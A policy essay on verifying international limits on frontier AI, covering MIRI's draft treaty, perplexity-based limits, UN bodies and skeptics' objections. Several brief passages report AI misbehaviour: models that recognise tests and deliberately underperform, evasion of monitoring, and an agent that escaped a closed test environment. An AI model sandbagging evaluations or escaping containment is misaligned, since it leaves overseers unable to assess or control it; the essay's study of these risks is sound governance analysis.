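MIRI's researchers have drafted a strict agreement, article by article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to advance it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. They define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

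The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep using their existing models but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are severe, since by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴.

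Each government would also have 120 days to move every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a declared facility, meaning a site that it had reported and opened to agreed checks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

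An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, review training plans and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

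Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a translation model with 10²³ operations. China would first report the run to the technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. The run could start only after both had agreed in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

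Neither government would have to rely on this shared system. Washington and Beijing would keep watching each other with satellites, intercepted signals and other national technical means, and the technical body would give both governments its information about declared runs. The Americans would not have to trust China or an international staff whose head China had helped to choose. Separate efforts would also be more likely to find a secret project. Two independent checks that each had a 45% chance of finding one would together have a chance of about 70%, though the chance would be lower if the same disguise could fool both.

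The Council approves challenge inspections by consensus. These are visits to a site that a party finds suspicious, so the treaty would have to prevent a suspected country from using its veto to keep inspectors out.

A limit on operations also becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only about 3.7 × 10²² operations to do what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans some research into better methods. Perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This looks like the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper without the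 chips or electricity use that would reveal a training run.

The treaty would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, but a country that expelled the inspectors could then begin a banned training run almost immediately. If the parties instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's researchers chose to keep the chips and rely on other governments to respond quickly, first through diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the project.

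They concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 would fit that first stage.

### Choosing what to limit

An agreement could limit at least four different things, and a country could evade each limit in a different way. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

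| What the agreement limits | What a checker has to establish | A way round the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many chips ran, for how long, and on what task | Better methods that need less compute |
| A capability, such as designing a pathogen | What the finished model can do | A model that conceals the ability, or tests that miss it |
| A use, such as AI research without human oversight | What every copy of the model is doing | Running a copy somewhere else |
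| A performance measure, such as skill at predicting text | How the model scores on an agreed test | Improving the model in ways the score does not register |

Recent evidence counts against high compute limits. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including models that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far fewer, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The 10²⁷-operation limit used as an example earlier would have stopped none of them. A limit low enough to matter would also catch many harmless projects, creating more sites to inspect and more false alarms.

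A capability limit comes closer to what people fear, but testers are struggling to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A model also has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then its weights may leak.

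Limits on use may be the easiest to accept because both countries keep their models. The declarations from Lima and Shenzhen are of this kind. But to verify such a limit, a checker would have to follow every copy of a model for as long as it ran. Engineers are trying to break that task into smaller claims that a party could prove. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the examples of proving that certain chips are only running finished models, or that the model on them has passed agreed tests. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some possible evidence of compliance with a limit on automated research: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and where its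 compute goes.

### What AI developers have proposed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They worried mainly that AI systems would take over designing their successors before anyone could be sure of the systems' goals. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

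The petition asked for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to stop. Governments would need that ability before they could promise each other to slow down. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also talked with the White House about building tools for slowing down.

In November, OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity, a score for how uncertain a language model is when it predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A lower score means better predictions. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

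Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction is behind most of the progress in AI, so developers could use a model's prediction score to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit on this score until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 in OpenAI's own measurements and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

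Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did explain why they want the limits to be shared. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The same reasoning applies between countries, because a limit that only American companies kept would leave Chinese developers free to overtake them.

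Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. A limit on perplexity accounts for those gains because perplexity measures the result, which gives it a clear advantage over a limit on compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better measure than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure.

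Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have held back GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

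Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number by changing how it trains or tests a model. Even honest figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 pieces and the other into 2,000, their scores per piece are 1.0 and 0.65. Inspectors could solve this by scoring models per character on the same text, provided neither side had seen it in advance.

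The third objection is the most serious for a treaty. Companies that could not lower their loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A combination makes sense for governments too, but it would still have to include compute. Inspectors can only score models they know about, and the best chance of finding a secret model is to find the chips that trained it. Governments could therefore monitor chips to look for hidden projects and use the tests to decide which known projects could go ahead.

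### Unequal limits and the states outside the deal

The constraints on both countries that the former Biden official Chris McGuire hopes for could differ for each side. Equal limits would require the country that is ahead to give up more. If both countries capped their capacity in the largest machines at China's present level, the United States would have to shut down four-fifths of its capacity and China none. An American president would have trouble defending that. If both cut their capacity by half, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage and would be far more likely to sign.

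Beijing would have good reasons to refuse. A treaty like that would make a temporary weakness permanent, and it would give China less warning of a breach. A country with five times as many chips can complete the same run in a fifth of the time, so a banned run that took China 290 days would take the United States 58. Chinese inspectors would need to visit more often, or the Americans would have to give something in return, such as looser export controls. The naval treaty of 1922 is also a discouraging precedent. It allowed Japan fewer capital ships than Britain or the United States, and Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934.

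Other governments may object that they were not consulted. A treaty cannot legally bind a state that has not consented to it, but MIRI's draft would still bar non-members from owning or operating AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Members would help to dissuade them, or at least not obstruct this effort. Countries that joined would live under limits that two governments had set, and those two governments could veto any change. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules and inspections without becoming a party, as it already does with nuclear safeguards.

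MIRI's researchers answer that if superintelligence could kill everyone, other countries are already exposed to a danger they did not consent to, and a race between Washington and Beijing gives them no vote either. That argument fully justifies limits that the two powers place on themselves, since those limits take nothing from anyone else. It justifies denying chips to other countries only if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, and many governments are not convinced that it is.

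Many of them also have different priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Under MIRI's draft, countries that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Governments that want to develop their own AI may think this would keep them customers of the two countries that already lead.

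## The case for working through the United Nations

Governments that worry that they will remain customers of the two AI powers have the same voting power as the United States and China in the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. Supporters of a UN role argue that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the rules so far, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, made this argument in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which it issued as the first worldwide meeting on AI governance began.

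Other countries affect how far the United States and China can trust each other. An American or Chinese company can rent chips in a third country, so if the two governments inspected only each other, they could miss part of what they had agreed to limit. The third country would be more likely to admit inspectors if it had helped write the rules. Spain's representative told the General Assembly in February 2026 that AI requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

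Supporters also expect a UN arrangement to outlast the leaders who make it. The US-China dialogue of September 2026 depends heavily on Trump and Xi, and a later president could drop it. A new UN Secretary-General could not abolish the UN's AI meetings, because the General Assembly created them, but could neglect them, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out. That could happen soon, because António Guterres, who has championed the meetings, leaves office at the end of 2026.

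On 1 July 2026, at the launch of the UN's first scientific report on AI, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to a United Nations transcript. He warned that governments and their citizens would lose influence over the technology if it kept developing without common rules. In Geneva five days later, he asked whether the world would govern AI together "or let it govern us" and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. These appeals concern shared rules and fair access more than ways for rivals to check on each other.

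The UN's membership is nearly universal, but it does not include Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, and Beijing opposes Taiwan's taking part as a state. An agreement that relied on counting chips at the factory would need a side arrangement with Taiwan, like the one MIRI's researchers suggest.

### What the UN's AI bodies may do

The UN's current work on AI governance grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they promised to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025, without a vote, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

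| Body or agreement | What it provides | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | A shared political commitment to cooperate on digital technology, including AI | Not legally binding |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | One report a year, briefs on single topics, and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly | Reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy |
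| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A meeting of up to two days each year, followed by a summary from its two co-chairs | Discussion only |

None of these can inspect a laboratory, a data centre or a model. The Panel can't demand records from a company, and the Dialogue can't give orders to governments. Resolution 79/325 also limits both to non-military matters, so neither can address human control of nuclear weapons and military operations, the subjects on which Washington and Beijing have made their clearest declarations.

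The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but Ukraine objected to the Russian expert because of his reported links to a state-owned bank. An inspectorate would probably face more such complaints, because its staff would see secrets, whereas the Panel reviews published research.

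The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. Delegates wanted to make AI serve development, narrow the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, and protect human rights, especially those of children. They also agreed that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four areas covers limits on the most advanced models or checks between states.

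The next session takes place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly can use the results when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, and it may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. Supporters of verification could use that review to ask for stronger mandates for the two bodies, but opponents could use it to close them.

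### What the Panel found about checking AI

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes how little outsiders can check today. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outside body verifies them. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

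Better access would solve only part of the problem. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, so even an honest inspector could miss a dangerous ability. One remedy is a program trained to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than they usually get.

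Chinese inspectors would need permission to examine the strongest American models, which are closed. American inspectors could download most Chinese models because their weights are public. But if they found a danger in one after its release, it would be too late to contain it, since nobody can monitor or recall the copies.

The Panel also found that a single company supplies at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan produces the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. A checker could learn a lot from these companies' sales records. ASML and TSMC are outside both the United States and mainland China, which supports the argument that a two-country agreement would need help from others.

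The Panel calls AI verification "an open challenge", referring to checking that AI systems work as intended, not that states comply with agreements. Any agreement that limits what a model may do would require both, because inspectors would need a reliable test of the model before they could determine whether the state was complying.

The Panel made no policy recommendations. At the launch, a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs it, answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The report does call a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and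 scientists, which comes close to a recommendation.

Restraint is a drawback for anyone who wants action, but it may be useful in a dispute between rivals. American and Chinese experts approved the same account of how models evade tests, so negotiators could start from it. Ressa described the findings as the minimum that all the members could agree on. However, the experts did not speak for their governments, and neither government has to accept their conclusions.

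### The American objection

The United States allowed resolution 79/325 to pass without a vote but later opposed what the resolution had created. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

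In February 2026 the American delegation asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to its core missions and listed international peace and security first. An agreement to prevent a dangerous race between the two AI powers would arguably be part of that mission.

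Some American reasons concern China. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan makes it policy to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Kratsios also dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". If a government thinks the danger is exaggerated and the forum favours its rival, it has little reason to accept UN rules.

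US opposition has softened slightly in practice. In June 2026 a State Department official rejected global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The United States then attended the Geneva Dialogue, though only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. By September, Washington had agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with Beijing. It objects much more to making rules at the UN than to discussing AI risks with China.

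The 117 votes were enough to create a panel over American objections, but the General Assembly cannot force the United States to open its data centres to inspection, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI machines, so it could make any system of checks meaningless by staying out.

### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

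Trump himself suggested a UN role in verification the day before Kratsios spoke. He told the General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Governments negotiated a verification protocol for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. Those are also two of the main objections to inspecting AI laboratories.

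An AI system could help by comparing scientific papers, equipment sales, satellite images and disease reports with what each country has declared. It would still need people to follow up its alarms. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant laboratories in the world and five of them are secretly working on weapons. A system that flagged 80% of the guilty laboratories and only 1% of the innocent ones would produce about 104 alarms, and just four would be real:

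5 × 0.8 + 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 4 + 100

Someone would have to visit the 104 sites or find another way to clear the innocent ones. Other governments would also need to trust the system. If an American company built it, China would want to know what data the system used and whether anyone had trained it to overlook American laboratories. Both countries could run it on the same evidence and compare the results, but each would have to trust that the other had not withheld evidence.

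Trump gave no design or timetable in his speech, and more than a year later the convention still has no verification system. None of the UN's new bodies is an obvious place for one. The Panel treats biological risks as outside its mandate where they concern the military domain. Still, the proposal weakens the claim that Washington opposes on principle any UN role in verification.

### China's line and the new organisation in Shanghai

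China has consistently said that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. On 1 July 2024 China led a General Assembly resolution on helping countries to build AI capacity, a little over three months after the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on safe AI. Both passed without a vote, but the American position has changed considerably since then.

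When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many developing countries want this too, and it suits Beijing, which objects to American limits on access to chips. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2024 resolution offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. The United States can infer little from China's support for the UN as a forum about what China would let anyone check.

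China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for innovation and for narrowing the "intelligence gap" between countries, and as compatible with the UN. A Chinese action plan published on the day of Li's proposal called the UN the main channel for AI governance.

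Whether WAICO helps or competes with the UN will depend on what it does. If it trains engineers and shares open models, it could meet the need that governments ranked first in the UN's consultations. If it sets its own safety standards, a government that disliked a UN standard could choose WAICO's instead. Tanner and colleagues lean towards seeing it as a competitor, describing it as part of an alternative structure for AI governance. But participants in a discussion they organised thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones.

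The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Washington would have little reason to trust a safety certificate from a Shanghai-based organisation with no Western members, and Beijing would feel the same about one from Pax Silica. The UN has an advantage because both countries already belong to it, so it could also host an arrangement between the two.

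### Red lines and the Manchester Compact

Some Chinese and Western scientists, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have asked for more than any UN body now offers. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for global, verifiable red lines.

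Their Venice statement of 2024, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes how checks could begin within each country. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. Each government would require developers to test their models regularly and admit independent auditors, with stricter rules once a model passed an early-warning threshold. An international body would bring national authorities together, develop common standards and eventually audit each country's rules. States could enforce the standards by limiting market access for those that failed to meet them.

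Starting with domestic regulators would protect secrets, because foreign inspectors would not enter laboratories at first. But each country would still have to rely on the honesty of the other's regulator, which is the original problem. The scientists therefore wanted new methods, including tamper-resistant records and features built into chips, to confirm test results and declared training runs without exposing private data. They proposed independent funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

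Some of their red lines would also be hard to judge. The Panel cites reports that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, so AI systems already help improve their successors. An inspector would have to decide whether people had given meaningful approval, which a signed form would not prove.

In September 2025, before becoming the Panel's co-chair, Ressa presented a public appeal at the UN for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The Dialogue will miss that deadline because it does not meet again until May 2027.

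Britain plans to try a smaller forum than the United Nations, the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

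The G20 includes the United States and China but leaves out most UN members as individual states. It could move faster because fewer governments have to agree, though it also works by consensus. Independent checks would do more for trust between Washington and Beijing than any other part of the plan. Their value would depend on who chose the checkers and whether each government could see what they found in the other country. If each country appointed its own checkers and kept the results to itself, the compact would add little to what the two governments could already tell each other.

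### Autonomous weapons and the pace of consensus

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are critics' best evidence that consensus takes too long. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Its parties decide by consensus, and on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

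AI will change a great deal in that time. The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubling every four to seven months. If that pace continued for two years, the tasks would become about 11 to 64 times as long:

2^(24/7) ≈ 11 and 2^(24/4) = 64

Definitions based on today's systems could be out of date before the experts finish. The talks may still produce a definition of human involvement, which the Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi lacks. A text that said when a person must approve an attack would give both governments a standard to cite, even if nobody could inspect the software.

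The UN's defenders say it can move faster than its reputation suggests. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said the Geneva Dialogue would show that the organisation was not "too slow to act". The Panel's members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, but it came 21 months after governments had promised to create the Panel. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in Beijing and, only four months later, on an incident channel in Washington, although neither agreement included any checks.

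The need for consensus explains only some of the delay. The General Assembly can decide by majority, as it did when it appointed the Panel, but it can't make the outvoted countries comply. The Security Council can act within days and bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. States also disagree about whether the Council should have a role in AI governance, according to the Stimson Center. Replacing consensus with voting would therefore speed up decisions, but it wouldn't make the United States or China obey them.

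Chatham House suggests that smaller groups of willing countries do technical work and bring the results to the UN. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries aim for a minimum level of compatibility between their AI rules by 2027. They would agree on terms, risk categories, incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. Chatham House thinks this could help countries outside the rivalry but could not impose binding limits on the United States or China. Still, the two governments have no public definition of the incidents their new channel should cover, and they could borrow one from this work without accepting UN authority over their laboratories.

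## The case against relying on any such agreement

Some people in both Washington and Beijing think neither country should rely on the other's promises about AI, and a shared definition of an AI incident would mean little to them. They don't necessarily oppose talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who speaks for the American side in the AI dialogue, makes one of their main arguments.

### A lead instead of a promise

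The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A lead is attractive because it doesn't depend on China being honest. If American engineers have the stronger model, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do, and they don't need inspectors in Beijing.

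How well this works depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose American companies need nine months to repair most of the flaws that a new model reveals. With a 12-month lead, they finish before a Chinese model of the same ability appears. With a six-month lead, roughly what MIRI's researchers estimated in late 2025, attackers have three months to exploit unrepaired systems. A lead also doesn't protect against an accident in an American laboratory, and it would end immediately if a thief copied the model's weights.

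Doubters can accept all this and still prefer that the United States keep its lead, because if an agreement failed, it might have given up its advantage and received nothing. How much that would matter depends partly on whether the race has an end. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts the Biden administration, which thought a country could lead in AI without ever winning, with the Trump administration, which thinks the race "can and should be won". A pause that shortens the lead by a few months could decide the outcome if the race can be won, but would matter less if it has no end. Werbach also doubts that either country would give up AI tools for cyberattacks or recruiting spies, so a deal might leave out some of the systems that each side fears most.

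Trump himself objects to regulation in general. He told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). American officials had told the United Nations much the same. The worry is reasonable for broad rules, since regulators can't predict which methods will prove useful and may block some of them. It is less convincing against a narrow deal that counts chips in large data centres and does not regulate products.

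### Unequal openness

Yang (2025) argues that agreements between the two countries suffer from an "asymmetry in verifiability". Jianli Yang, a Chinese dissident who runs an advocacy group in the United States, was writing about the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in autumn 2025. He describes the American concessions as "transparent, measurable, and reversible" and the Chinese ones as vague and hard to monitor. Any importer can confirm that Washington has cut a tariff, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that Chinese police are working hard to stop the flow of fentanyl, as Trump said he expected of Xi.

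The same argument applies to AI. American laboratories face investigative reporters, lawsuits and congressional hearings, and more than a thousand of their employees signed a public petition about the risks of their work. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret government project would take a far greater personal risk. In the earlier example, where a cheater gained 4 if undetected and lost 6 if caught, a 40% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If China had a 60% chance of discovering a secret American training run and the United States had a 25% chance of discovering a Chinese one, the treaty would deter the United States but not China.

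This is a good argument against unverified promises, but it partly supports inspections, because the Americans would learn more from them than the Chinese would. Beijing would probably resist inspections for the same reason. The asymmetry is also less clear for AI than for trade, because anyone can download most Chinese models, while the strongest American ones are closed.

Yang counts Washington's ability to reverse its concessions as a strength, but a Chinese negotiator would see it as a weakness. A concession that a president can withdraw with a signature is easy to observe, but China would have little assurance that it would still be in place the following year.

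### China's complaint about safety rules

Chinese skeptics suspect that American safety rules are meant to keep Chinese companies out. Dong says that terms such as "safety case", a developer's argument that its system is safe enough to use, have become tools of industrial policy. By this account, access to the strongest American models depends more on an institution's geopolitical camp than on its safety record, so a Chinese one could pass every test and still be refused.

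Several Chinese scholars take a similar view in an article by People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law says abuse of the concept of security has severely undermined trust in technological cooperation. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Beijing think tank, says the US government sees leadership in AI as central to keeping its global position. If Li is right, China should expect that any rule Washington proposes will preserve the American lead. But the scholars want more cooperation, and one of them, Chen Qi of Tsinghua University, suggests starting in "non-sensitive areas", where a broken promise would do the least harm.

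In October 2026, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry objected that China keeps AI "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A government has good reasons to keep a rival's software off its computers, and Beijing has spent years replacing foreign technology in its state offices. But when a rule excludes suppliers by nationality, a supplier's engineers have no way to prove that it deserves an exception.

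### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Doubters in Washington often cite the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. They pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also planned a twice-yearly dialogue to review how quickly and how well each answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

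The best public evidence of what happened next comes from the American security company FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It records 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. That is a fall of more than 90%. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

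The decline in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and pressure from the US government. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and by September 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. The pledge may have helped, but it came after these threats of punishment.

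FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it described the remaining hackers as more focused and calculated, which could have made them harder to detect. Suppose it caught every intrusion in 2014 but only one in four in 2016. The five it detected in 2016 would then represent 20 real intrusions, still about 71% fewer than in 2014. So the decline was probably real, though perhaps smaller than FireEye recorded.

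It is harder to say whether China kept the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them collected data on navigational software at an American technology company. Such software can guide a civilian airliner or a missile, so whether the pledge banned this theft depended on who was going to use the data, which network logs can't show.

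In November 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative announced that China had not fundamentally changed its practices on technology and intellectual property (USTR 2018). Its report cited Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency, who described a "resurgence" of attempted hacking and theft, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds* reported that China largely denied there was a problem.

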